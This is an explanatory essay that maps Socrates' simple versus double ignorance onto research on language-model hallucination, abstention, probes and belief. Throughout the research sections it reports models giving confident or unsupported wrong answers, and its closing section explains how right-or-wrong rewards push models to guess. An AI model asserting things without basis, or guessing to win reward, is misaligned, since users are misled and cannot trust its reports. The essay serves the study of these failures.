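# Teaching Language Models to Say "I Do Not Know": The Socratic Difference Between Not Knowing and Wrongly Thinking One Knows

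## What separates not knowing from wrongly thinking one knows?

Many people now ask large language models, which are computer programs that write text, questions they would once have taken to a reference book or an expert. A model will answer almost any question, even when it doesn't know the answer, and its wrong answers usually read just like its right ones. Developers therefore train models to reply "I do not know" when they lack the answer. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) treats the problem as one of self-knowledge, a term it takes from philosophy, and ties it to a model's ability to recognise what it knows and what it does not.

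This training is based on a distinction Socrates draws in Plato's *Apology* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914) between people who lack knowledge and recognize that they lack it, and people who lack it but think they have it. He considers the second condition much worse. Whether a language model can be in either condition, and whether training can move it from one to the other, depends on exactly how the two differ.

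### The oracle and the search for a wiser man

The *Apology* is Socrates' defence speech against charges of corrupting the young and not believing in the city's gods. In it, he tries to explain to the jury why so many people dislike him. Some years before, his friend Chaerephon had asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates. The Pythia, the priestess who gave the god Apollo's answers, replied that no one was. This puzzled Socrates, because he was conscious of having no wisdom, great or small, yet believed a god could not lie. After a long time, and with great reluctance, he set out to test the oracle by looking for a single person wiser than himself, who would be a counterexample.

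He began with an unnamed politician. Many people thought the man wise, as did the man himself most of all, but when Socrates questioned him, he turned out not to be. Socrates tried to show him this, and the man hated him for it. Socrates reasoned that neither of them knew anything "fine and good", but that he had one small advantage, because "what I do not know I do not think I know either". He went on to question others with still greater reputations and found the same thing. The most admired people seemed to him almost the most deficient.

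The poets failed in another way. Socrates asked them what their most carefully written poems meant, and nearly any bystander could explain the poems better than they could. He concluded that poets, like prophets, compose by natural gift and inspiration, and say many fine things without knowing what they are talking about. So a person can produce good and even true sentences without the knowledge that ordinarily lies behind them. Worse, the poets believed that their poetry made them the wisest of men in everything else.

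Socrates questioned the craftsmen last and found that they did have knowledge. They knew many fine things that he did not, and to that extent they were wiser. But each of them, because he practised his own art well, also thought himself very wise in "the other most important matters", and this folly overshadowed his skill. Socrates asked himself whether he would rather have both their wisdom and their folly or neither, and chose neither. The craftsmen are probably the most useful of the three groups for thinking about a language model, because it also has a great deal of real competence. Their case shows that the fault can be limited to particular subjects. A man can know how to build a ship and still be quite wrong about how much he knows of justice, and his success in shipbuilding makes him more confident about justice.

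Socrates concluded from all this that the oracle meant that only the god is wise and that human wisdom is worth little or nothing. It had used his name only as an example, to say that the wisest person is the one who recognises, as Socrates does, that his wisdom is worthless.

Socrates never says "I know that I know nothing" in the *Apology*, though popular summaries reduce the story to that line. It comes from later writers. Cicero has a Latin version, and Diogenes Laertius, writing hundreds of years after the events, lists among the sayings of Socrates that he knew nothing except the fact of his own ignorance. The line also overstates the ignorance Socrates professes. He says that he knew "practically nothing" in comparison with the craftsmen, and elsewhere in the speech he flatly claims to know that it is evil to do injustice. Lesher (1987), in *Socrates' Disavowal of Knowledge*, counts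 nine claims to knowledge in the *Apology* alone. Forster (2007), in *Socrates' Profession of Ignorance*, interprets the professed ignorance as covering ethical matters but not everyday knowledge such as the craftsmen's.

The more important error in the slogan is its form. "I know that I do not know" is a claim to self-knowledge, but after leaving the politician Socrates says only that he does not think that he knows. Lesher calls Socratic wisdom an expertise merely "in not thinking" and contrasts it with the fuller self-knowledge that Socrates examines in another dialogue, the *Charmides*. This description may be too weak, since a stone does not think that it knows anything either, and Socrates describes himself as "conscious" of not being wise. The state he claims for himself, recognised ignorance, falls between a stone's mere absence of belief and the self-knowledge claimed in the slogan.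 He lacks the answer and treats himself as lacking it, in what he says and in what he does next.

Scholars still dispute whether Socrates claims to *know* that he is ignorant, and whether he could do so without contradicting himself. Gregory Vlastos, in *Socrates' disavowal of knowledge* (1985, reprinted in 1993), rejected both the older view that the profession of ignorance is a teaching trick and the view that Socrates has given up knowledge and settles for true belief. He argued that Socrates uses "know" in two senses. Socrates denies having infallible knowledge but claims a weaker kind, which consists of whatever has so far survived cross-examination. His awareness of his own ignorance would be knowledge of this weaker kind. Lesher objects that a fallible method does not call for a second meaning of the word. Car mechanics are fallible too, yet someone who says that his car is repaired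 means "repaired", not "uncertainly repaired", even though he may be wrong. Lesher instead proposes that Socrates denies knowing general truths about virtue while claiming to know that particular acts are wrong. According to a review of Gail Fine's *Essays in Ancient Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fine takes Socrates to mean that he is aware of lacking the high-level knowledge that amounts to wisdom, which is no contradiction. The reviewer doubts that a division into high-level and low-level knowledge makes sense within Plato's framework. These readings differ over how strong a term to use for Socrates' grasp of his own ignorance, but even a modest grasp is enough to distinguish him from the politician.

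### Why the second condition is worse

The *Apology* shows the difference between the two conditions but does little to explain why it matters so much. The explanation comes in *Alcibiades 1*, a dialogue attributed to Plato and translated by W. R. M. Lamb in 1927. Whether Plato wrote it is uncertain, but the reasoning does not depend on who did. Ancient readers accepted the dialogue as his, and the German scholar Friedrich Schleiermacher attacked it in 1809 as "very insignificant and poor". *Authenticity of the Alcibiades I* (Jirsa, 2009) finds that scholars are still divided, though fewer now dismiss the work without argument.

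Socrates shows Alcibiades, a gifted young man about to enter politics, that people waver over a question only when they do not know the answer but think they do. Alcibiades has noticed with alarm that he keeps changing his answers about justice and advantage. Socrates asks whether he would waver in the same way if asked how many eyes he had. He would not, because he knows. Socrates then asks whether he knows how to climb up to heaven. Alcibiades does not, but he is not confused about it, because he does not suppose that he knows.

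Socrates then moves from confusion to mistakes. Alcibiades cannot prepare a fine dish, so he leaves it to the cook. On a ship, he would leave the steering to the helmsman rather than puzzle over whether to push the tiller inwards or outwards. People act when they think they know what they are doing, and hand the matter over to someone else when they think they do not. Since those who know do not go wrong, and those who know that they do not know leave the task to others, all mistakes in action must come from those who do not know but think they do.

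This argument is too quick to be a proof. A passenger who hands the ship to an impostor makes a mistake even though he knows his own ignorance. *Socratic Ignorance, Intellectual Humility and Intellectual Autonomy*, a recent article on the social side of these dialogues, addresses the difficulty that a layperson often cannot tell a real expert from someone who merely claims to be one. The argument also assumes that there is a helmsman on board, but Socrates had searched Athens for experts on the questions he cared about most and found none. A narrower claim still holds. A person who thinks he knows has no reason to ask for help, look anything up or hold back, so none of the ordinary safeguards against error comes into play.

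Plato's *Sophist*, in Fowler's 1921 translation, makes the contrast a formal classification. The main speaker, a visitor from Elea, divides ignorance in two and sets apart one "large and grievous" kind, as weighty as all the others combined, which is thinking that one knows a thing when one does not. He attributes all the mistakes of the mind to it. He also gives it a separate treatment, because teaching can cure someone who merely lacks a trade, but a man who thinks himself wise will never be willing to learn what he believes he already knows, and scolding him achieves little.

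The treatment is cross-examination, which scholars call by its Greek name, *elenchus*. In Plato's description, the questioners collect a man's opinions, set them side by side and show him that they contradict one another "about the same things". He grows angry with himself and gentler towards others, and loses his inflated view of himself. The visitor compares this to medicine. Doctors hold that a body cannot benefit from food until they have removed whatever obstructs it, and a false opinion likewise blocks the teaching that would replace it. If the treatment succeeds, the man "thinks that he knows only what he knows, and no more". In the *Apology*, however, the people Socrates examines grow angry with him instead of with themselves.

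The names for the two conditions come from Benjamin Jowett's translation of Plato's *Laws*. In a discussion of how a lawgiver should grade offences, an Athenian names ignorance as a third cause of crime, after anger and pleasure. He divides it into "simple ignorance", the source of lighter offences, and "double ignorance", in which the offender also has a "conceit of wisdom" and thinks he knows all about things he knows nothing about. He says double ignorance leads to great crimes when joined to power, but only to errors in the weak, such as children and old people, and that the law should treat these errors very mildly.

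As the *Laws* describes it, simple ignorance need not be the recognised ignorance of Socrates. Someone who has never heard of the planet Neptune lacks the answer to every question about it but is not convinced of any wrong answer. His ignorance is simple, but he has not recognised it, because the question has never come up. Recognised ignorance also requires the person to meet the question and treat himself as lacking the answer.

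A person whose opinion happens to be true is still doubly ignorant if they wrongly think they know it. Later in the *Apology*, Socrates gives the fear of death as an example. People fear death as if they knew it to be the greatest of evils, while for all anyone knows it may be the greatest of blessings. Socrates faults them for thinking they know, whether or not they are right about death. Tests of language models tend not to detect double ignorance when the answer is correct, since they mostly mark answers as right or wrong and give a lucky answer full credit.

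### How recognised ignorance shows itself

If recognised ignorance is a way of treating oneself, it should show in behaviour, and the dialogues suggest three signs of it.

The first difference is that people who know they lack knowledge defer to those who have it. Alcibiades leaves the cooking to the cook and the steering to the helmsman. *Socratic Ignorance, Intellectual Humility and Intellectual Autonomy* bases its main argument on this difference. Nobody can know much in a society of specialists, so ignorance does little harm as long as people recognize the limits of their own knowledge and rely on what others know. People with what the article calls "stubborn ignorance" don't get this help because they see no need for it.

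Someone who recognizes that they do not know also inquires. This mark matters most when there is no one to defer to. After the politician disappointed him, Socrates went on to question the poets and then the craftsmen, and he tells the jury that he is still questioning people. The medical comparison in the *Sophist* gives the reason, which is that learning can begin only when the opinion blocking it is gone.

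Someone who knows that he does not know avoids acting on a wrong opinion. For example, a ship's passenger who knows he cannot steer leaves the tiller alone. Socrates, unlike those who fear death, does not act on a belief about death that he cannot support.

A system can show one of these marks without the others, and the third is by far the easiest to produce. In a language model, the third mark amounts to withholding the answer, and a program that replied "I do not know" to every question would show it perfectly. The other two require more. A model that defers would send the user to a source or specialist that can settle the matter, and a model that inquires would run a search or ask which of two people with the same name the user means. Even this conduct is only evidence of the underlying state, since a developer could write a rule that produces it. But a system that shows only the third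 mark gives rather weak grounds for crediting it with anything like what Socrates had.

### How a language model produces an answer

To ask which of these conditions a model is in, one needs to know roughly what happens between the question and the answer. The model first receives the question as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is in essence a very large mathematical function, with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and from the sequence so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities: if token *i* has the score zᵢ, its probability is

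pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. Many current systems write out pages of working before they answer, or call a search engine on the way, but the working and the search request come out of the same loop.

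Because the probabilities in this procedure always add up to one, there is always a next token, whether or not the model has relevant information. "I do not know" is a string of tokens like any other, and it appears when the model makes it more probable than the alternatives.

The function works in layers, often several dozen of them. At each layer, the model has a list of thousands of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Nobody designs what the individual numbers stand for, but researchers can record them and look for patterns, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from hidden states. To build a probe that predicts errors, they ask the model a few thousand questions, save a hidden state *h* for each, and record whether the model went on to answer wrongly. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that w·h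 + b is high for the questions with wrong answers and low for the rest, and test the probe on held-out questions. If it predicts errors there too, the information is present in the hidden state, though the model may not use it.

Researchers often grade a probe, or any other warning signal, by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen question the model answered wrongly than for a randomly chosen question it answered correctly, with a tie counting as half. For example, if a signal gives two wrong answers the values 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it orders five of the six wrong-right pairs correctly. The exception is the pair 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

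Calibration is a different property: how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The model may state its confidence in words, or researchers may compute it from the model's probabilities. Computed confidence can mislead, since a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris" and so appear less certain about the city than it is. A signal can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. For example, a model that states 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% of them right has perfect calibration, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

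### How training shapes the answer

The parameters get their values in stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise p, the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The error is −log p, which is larger when p is low. The model learns a vast number of facts because they help with prediction. It also learns the form that answers take, so it may learn that a year follows "She was born in" without learning which year belongs to which person.

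Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, typically questions paired with good replies. It adjusts the model's parameters in the same way as the earlier training. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own replies, and a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward. The rule may draw on human raters' judgements, a second model that imitates such raters, or an automatic check of the answer. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. A rule that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I do not know" favours guessing, because a guess may earn a point and cannot lose one.

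A model that guesses will often produce a hallucination, a false or unfounded statement presented as fact. Developers look to abstention as the remedy. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, defines abstention broadly as the refusal to answer a query, which includes refusing because a request is harmful. It also recognises partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. The comparison with Socrates requires a narrower sense, declining to answer because knowledge or information is missing. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison does not do so out of ignorance, and may have the full recipe. Abstention training is any further training meant to make a model abstain when it would otherwise answer wrongly. Its typical side effect is over-abstention, in which the model declines questions it could have answered correctly.

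### Three models without the answer

Suppose a user asks a model for the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century poet, which the model has not learned, and the model replies that it does not know. This appears to be recognised ignorance, since the model lacks the answer and says so. We cannot tell from the reply alone whether it depends on the model's lack of knowledge or only on how the question looks.

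In the second case, the model is internally uncertain but answers anyway. Its probabilities are spread over a range of years, say 9% on 1861, 8% on 1858 and 7% on 1864, and a probe on its hidden states indicates that an error is likely. But the loop has to select something, and training has made a plain answer more probable than an admission of ignorance, so the model writes "She was born in 1861". This is an unsupported assertion, a definite answer given although the model's internal state signals that it lacks a basis for one. It is not double ignorance, because the conceit of knowledge is absent. In the *Apology*, the enemies of Socrates do something similar. When asked what he teaches, they have no idea, so they repeat the stock charges against all philosophers to avoid seeming at a loss. Socrates says that they "pretend to know". The comparison does not extend to their motive, since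 a model can produce the sentence without any wish to save face.

Only the third case is double ignorance. Suppose that a small model was trained on so much more text about Sydney than about Canberra that it gives Sydney a 97% probability of being the capital of Australia. It gives the same answer however often the user asks, reports high confidence if asked for a figure, and has no warning sign in its hidden states that any probe can find. Everything in the model that normally accompanies a right answer now accompanies a wrong one, which is the only sense in which one can safely call a program "convinced" of something false.

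The line between the last two cases is less clear than the examples suggest. Alcibiades kept changing his answers, but Socrates still concluded that he wrongly thought he knew, because Alcibiades believed each answer as he gave it and saw the conflict only under questioning. A model whose answers change between attempts may be in the same position, or it may have an internal sign of its uncertainty on every attempt and answer anyway. The user can't tell which, because he sees the same confident sentence with the wrong year in either case.

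## How can the two states be told apart in a language model?

A researcher can collect more evidence about a model than a user can. She can ask it the same question hundreds of times, reword the question, look up the probability of each token and record the hidden states. To classify a wrong answer as double ignorance, she has to show that the model lacks the right answer and is certain of the wrong one. Both conditions need definitions that a program can apply to thousands of questions, and the definitions in use often give different results for the same model and fact.

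### When a model counts as knowing a fact

The simplest test is to ask the model the same question several times. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) had each model answer a trivia question six times, once by taking the most probable token at every step and five times by drawing tokens at random. They counted the model as knowing the fact if all six answers matched the reference answer and as not knowing it if none did. They set aside questions with mixed results.

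Six answers to one wording show only whether the model can recall the fact when asked that way. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, therefore reworded each question up to thirty times, varied the instructions and sampling settings, and counted a fact as accessible if the model answered correctly even once. They checked that the rewordings didn't hint at the answer, and found that about ten are enough for stable results. The test can count lucky guesses as knowledge, since a model that guesses which ocean a trench lies in will be right in a few of thirty attempts. Among questions that a model first got wrong and then got right under some rewording, the median rate of correct answers was only 17% for a Google Gemma model and 13% for a Meta Llama model. The test can also miss knowledge, because an untried wording might succeed, so Kim and colleagues treat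 their count of missing facts as an upper limit.

A model may even hold an answer that hardly any amount of asking brings out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They collect 1,000 of a model's answers to a question, have a second model mark each as right or wrong, and compute

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

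This is the AUROC, calculated over the answers to a single question. The score can be the probability the model gives to an answer or the output of a probe on its hidden states, so the same formula measures both the knowledge a model expresses and the knowledge it holds internally. In extreme cases, a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one but practically never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so the repetition test would classify it as ignorant.

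In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) warn against treating an answer that can be read from a model's hidden states as a belief. They tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters on factual questions. Where a model had put a wrong token first, they tried to read the right token from its middle layers by three different methods. A method succeeded if the right token scored higher than up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. Depending on the model and the method, this happened for 23% to 43% of the failures. A control probe trained on shuffled labels succeeded for only 10% to 15%, so part of the signal is real. But the methods often picked out different questions, and all three agreed on just 10% to 16% of the failures. They also recovered only the first token of the answer. Editing the model's final state to favour that token usually made the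 model produce it, but the full answer was right for only about 30% to 38% of the failures.

### When a model counts as certain

The probability of the answer's first token is the measure of certainty that takes the least computation. Some researchers instead use the gap in probability between the top two candidates for that token. Neither measures certainty about the rest of the answer. If a model writes years in two tokens, it may give "18" a probability of 95% because the century is clear, but spread the probability for the second token evenly over all the years in that century.

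Agreement among samples avoids this problem. The researcher draws several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the semantic entropy:

SE ≈ −(1/C) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ)

where C is the number of groups and p(cᵢ) is the probability of group *i*. If every answer means "Sydney", there is one group with probability 1 and the entropy is 0. If the answers divide among three years with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is about 1.17. A low value shows that the model is consistent, but it does not exclude an internal sign of doubt. Training may have fixed one answer so firmly that the model repeats it every time, even while a probe on its hidden states indicates an error.

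One can also ask the model how sure it is. Earlier research often found such statements unreliable, but they seem to have improved along with the models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, predicted models' responses to some prompts from their responses to others. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted responses over 90% as well as all the other responses together, but for weak models it did much worse. A stated probability is still text that the model has learned to write, and only tests of introspection can show whether it comes from the model's own state.

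### From one axis to two

In 2024, Simhi and colleagues began by looking only at what a model knows. They wanted to separate errors a model makes because it lacks a fact from errors it makes despite having it. To find the second kind, they took the questions a model had answered correctly all six times and asked them again after a different opening. The mildest opening told the model to be factual and precise. Another put the request in the voice of an invented character. A third, full of deliberate typing errors, described two students, Alice and Bob, who need only half marks to pass a test. The harshest placed three other questions with wrong answers before the real question.

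Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B then got between 4% and 24% of these questions wrong. Even the instruction to be factual produced errors. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when that instruction came before the question.

The two kinds of error respond differently to prompting. Simhi and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to be factual even if the text had faults. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only about 1% to 3% of those made without it. The difference also shows in the model's hidden states, though less clearly. A probe sorted cases into right answers, errors despite knowledge and errors without it. It was right about half the time after the milder openings and 60% to 70% of the time after the harshest, compared with one third by chance.

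*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) added a measure of certainty and applied it to errors that models make despite knowing the answer. It did not cover cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer and has no better one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) then classified models' answers by both knowledge and certainty. By the six-answer test, the three models knew the answers to about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and lacked the answers to about 30%. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into a search engine, they knew roughly a third of the answers and lacked over 60%. Fewer than 6% of the questions in either set fell in between.

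Simhi and colleagues also found a way to check the knowledge axis. They averaged the hidden states that accompany right answers (F) and those that accompany wrong ones (H), and shifted the model's state *h* in the direction of the right ones as it answered:

h′ = h + α(F − H)

where α sets the strength of the push. The shift supplies no facts, so it should help only a model that already has the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the errors made without it. The gap supports the division. That the second figure is not zero suggests that the six-answer test records some facts as missing when the model has them.

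The researchers measured certainty by the first-token probability, the gap between the top two tokens and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold between certain and uncertain to minimize mistakes, counting wrong answers classed as certain and right answers classed as uncertain. They also balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes errors made with certainty harder to find. Even so, with prompts that imitate ordinary requests, models were certain in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make this worse. About a fifth of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-trained version about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

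The table gives an example for each cell of the grid, Simhi and colleagues' name for the cell, and its place among the Socratic states. The two errors in the upper row occurred in the 2024 experiments, but those experiments did not measure certainty, so the column each error appears in is an assumption. The examples in the lower row are invented.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
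| Model has the right answer | "What is the national animal of Greenland?" Answer: "Arctic fox", from a model that otherwise answers "polar bear". Name: certainty misalignment. Neither Socratic state fits. | "What is the technical term for a solid figure with five plane faces?" Answer: "pentagon", from a model that otherwise answers "pentahedron". Name: hesitation. Neither Socratic state fits. |
| Model lacks the right answer | "What is the capital of Australia?" Answer: "Sydney", every time. Name: uninformed guess. Double ignorance. | "When was this minor poet born?" Answer: "1861", with other years almost as probable. Name: informed hedging. Simple ignorance, which the model covers with an unsupported assertion. |

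The names in the lower row can mislead. An "uninformed guess" is an answer the model is certain of, and "informed hedging" is a wrong answer that may contain no hedge. The grid also covers only wrong answers, so it has no cell for recognised ignorance. It leaves out a model that replies "I do not know" about the poet, even though that model may be in the same internal state as one that writes "1861".

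*HACK* also doesn't give a rate for double ignorance. The range of 9% to 43% applies only to errors models made despite having the knowledge, and Simhi and colleagues report no certainty figures for errors made without it. Other researchers have counted convinced errors, which they call "delusions", but the share varies widely with the measure used.

### Errors that fit neither state

The upper row doesn't fit the Socratic scheme well, because simple and double ignorance both assume that the person lacks the answer. The model seems to have it, since luck hardly explains six right answers out of six. The cure is also different. The people Socrates questioned had to lose a false opinion before they could learn the truth, while the model may need only a better prompt. One could still argue that the model never had the answer, and that certainty misalignment is just double ignorance, because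 the model changes its answer as Alcibiades did, from "polar bear" after one opening to "Arctic fox" after another.

Kim and colleagues point to a closer human parallel. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. The wording of the question leads them to overlook what they know, but they hold no false belief about who built the ark.

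Psychologists call this slip a semantic illusion, and Kim and colleagues use the name for any wrong answer that some rewording of the question corrects. If no rewording corrects it, they call the error a confabulation when the model never voices doubt, and expressed uncertainty when it does so at least once. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%, but hardly changed the share of semantic illusions.

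So most of the apparent confabulations were not firm convictions. The fall from 36% to 4% probably exaggerates this, since a single admission of ignorance among all the rewordings and settings is enough to change the label. "Confident" also means only that the text expresses no doubt, so the original 36% must mix unsupported assertions with double ignorance. The remaining 4% are better candidates for double ignorance, though even these errors may come with internal signs of doubt.

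Current tools handle these remaining errors poorly. Kim and colleagues re-ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that rely on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to answers that admit uncertainty, which are not hallucinations under this definition. They missed half of the confabulations that remained after models were invited to say "I don't know". They also corrected about 30% of semantic illusions but no more than 4% of confabulations. Part of the trouble is that researchers rarely distinguish hallucination from uncertainty. Of 91 papers on hallucination from five leading conferences, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that researchers should separate the two, but only four had done so in their own work.

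### Whether a model has beliefs at all

In Plato, the doubly ignorant person believes that he knows, but some researchers deny that a language model believes anything. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet humans came to track the truth, at least in some areas, because doing so helped. Tracking the truth might help a model predict text in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this shows only that models could have beliefs. They also set aside another objection, made by Emily Bender and others, that a system trained on text alone has no connection between its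 words and the things they stand for.

One proposed test of whether a particular model has beliefs is to look inside it for a pattern that meets four conditions, each a matter of degree. The pattern must be accurate, so that the statements it marks as true are mostly true on subjects the model ought to know about. It must be coherent, so that if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it also marks a paraphrase as true and the negation as false. It must be uniform, working the same way for the locations of cities as for the sizes of numbers. Finally, the model must use the pattern in working out what to write.

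Probes that seem accurate can fail these conditions. One earlier probe distinguished true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so it was evidently detecting something other than truth.

The accuracy condition is especially hard to apply to double ignorance. Researchers have to test a belief probe on settled facts that the model presumably gets right, and on such facts truth coincides with many other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe. In double ignorance the model believes something false, so success on settled facts gives little evidence about whether the probe would still track the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein hope to extend the method to false beliefs once it works for true ones.

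Other researchers look for beliefs in behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. The paper also warns that attributing beliefs this way can be much harder with language models than with humans or animals, because what a model seems to believe changes easily with context and a model readily treats the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

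Smolin and Wilder put the behavioural idea to a test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player in a game of hidden roles is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. They asked about each case in 16 ways, some of which called for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all the responses to a case. The probability *P* of choosing to act on a given prompt depends on it by

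log(P/(1 − P)) = α + β · log(z/(1 − z))

with β positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the choice more likely. They estimated *z* from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. They did much worse for weak models, which also tended to decide differently when the same odds appeared as a bet.

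This gives some reason to speak of beliefs in strong current models, at least as a summary of how they behave. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still decline to call them beliefs. All three tasks also require judgement under uncertainty, so they only indirectly support saying that a model is convinced that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model's beliefs also depend partly on the conversation. When two of the models first reasoned about a case in writing, the line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities they then gave. A model may therefore be convinced of an error in one run and doubt it in another.

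Another test concerns the link between believing something and asserting it. The philosopher G. E. Moore observed in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. An unsupported assertion, such as giving "1861" as the poet's birth year, also breaks the rule that one should assert only what one believes.

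In 2024, models had trouble with statements about belief much simpler than Moore's sentence. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) told 15 models "I believe that p", where p was false, and asked "Do I believe that p?" The models correctly answered yes only 54% of the time. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer models on Moore's sentence. The models mostly judged it as people do, as worse than an ordinary statement but better than a flat contradiction. They also recognised that the sentence stops being odd when the speaker is reading its first half aloud from a worksheet. In that case, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points in models that reasoned before answering and 40 in models that did not.

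Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what a speaker called Robin would say in a given state of mind, and separately what state of mind would lead her to say a given sentence. The two sets of answers often conflicted. Most models judged that Robin would not use Moore's sentence if she disbelieved a fact against her own evidence, but when given the sentence, many of them named that state of mind as a possible source. Having the models reason before answering made such conflicts more common. In two of the four model families, over 89% of the written reasoning mentioned Moore by name, and the models seemed to apply a remembered rule about the sentence instead of working out what Robin believed. However, written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind an answer. The experiment also concerned Robin's assertions, not the models' own, so it gives evidence about how models understand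 assertion without belief but does not show whether they have beliefs of their own to misreport.

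## How are models trained to say "I do not know"?

Developers cannot directly program a model to recognise its own ignorance, which means treating itself as not knowing. They can train it to imitate the sentence "I do not know", or reward it for producing that sentence, and hope that it learns to do so when it does not know the answer. Abstention training also has to counteract earlier training, which mostly teaches models to guess.

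### Why ordinary training teaches guessing

The tendency begins in pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model which learns to imitate text will normally produce false statements even if the text contains none. Their proof compares writing sentences with the easier task of judging whether a given sentence is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge. Let E be the set of plausible false sentences and V the set of valid ones, and count a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. On a test made up half of valid sentences and half of random false ones,

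error rate ≥ 2 × (share of sentences misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of false sentences in what the model writes. The term δ compares the sentences above the cut-off in two ways, by the probability the model gives them in total and by their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. The ratio |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. No pattern lets a model work out a birthday it has never seen, so it judges such dates badly and writes them badly too. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

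Adding "I do not know" to the training text does not solve the problem, and the theorem still holds when the text includes it. A model that imitates its sources will state a date about as often as they do, whether or not it has learned the date.

Later training could correct this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short public summary of the research, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations to right-or-wrong grading. Under such grading, a model does best to guess however unsure it is, like a student in an exam where a blank earns nothing. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, offers partial credit, but may still score a fair answer containing a hallucination higher than "I do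 not know".

Such scores also influence which remedies developers adopt. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The check reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the share of questions answered correctly, from 49% to 42% in GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. If each error subtracts a point, however, the check raises GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the researchers included the scoring rule in the question, the check improved the score at every penalty they tried. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points per error, which is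 worse than the zero they would have scored by always abstaining.

This argument concerns how developers choose among models and methods. The incentive is more direct when developers train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, because the standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

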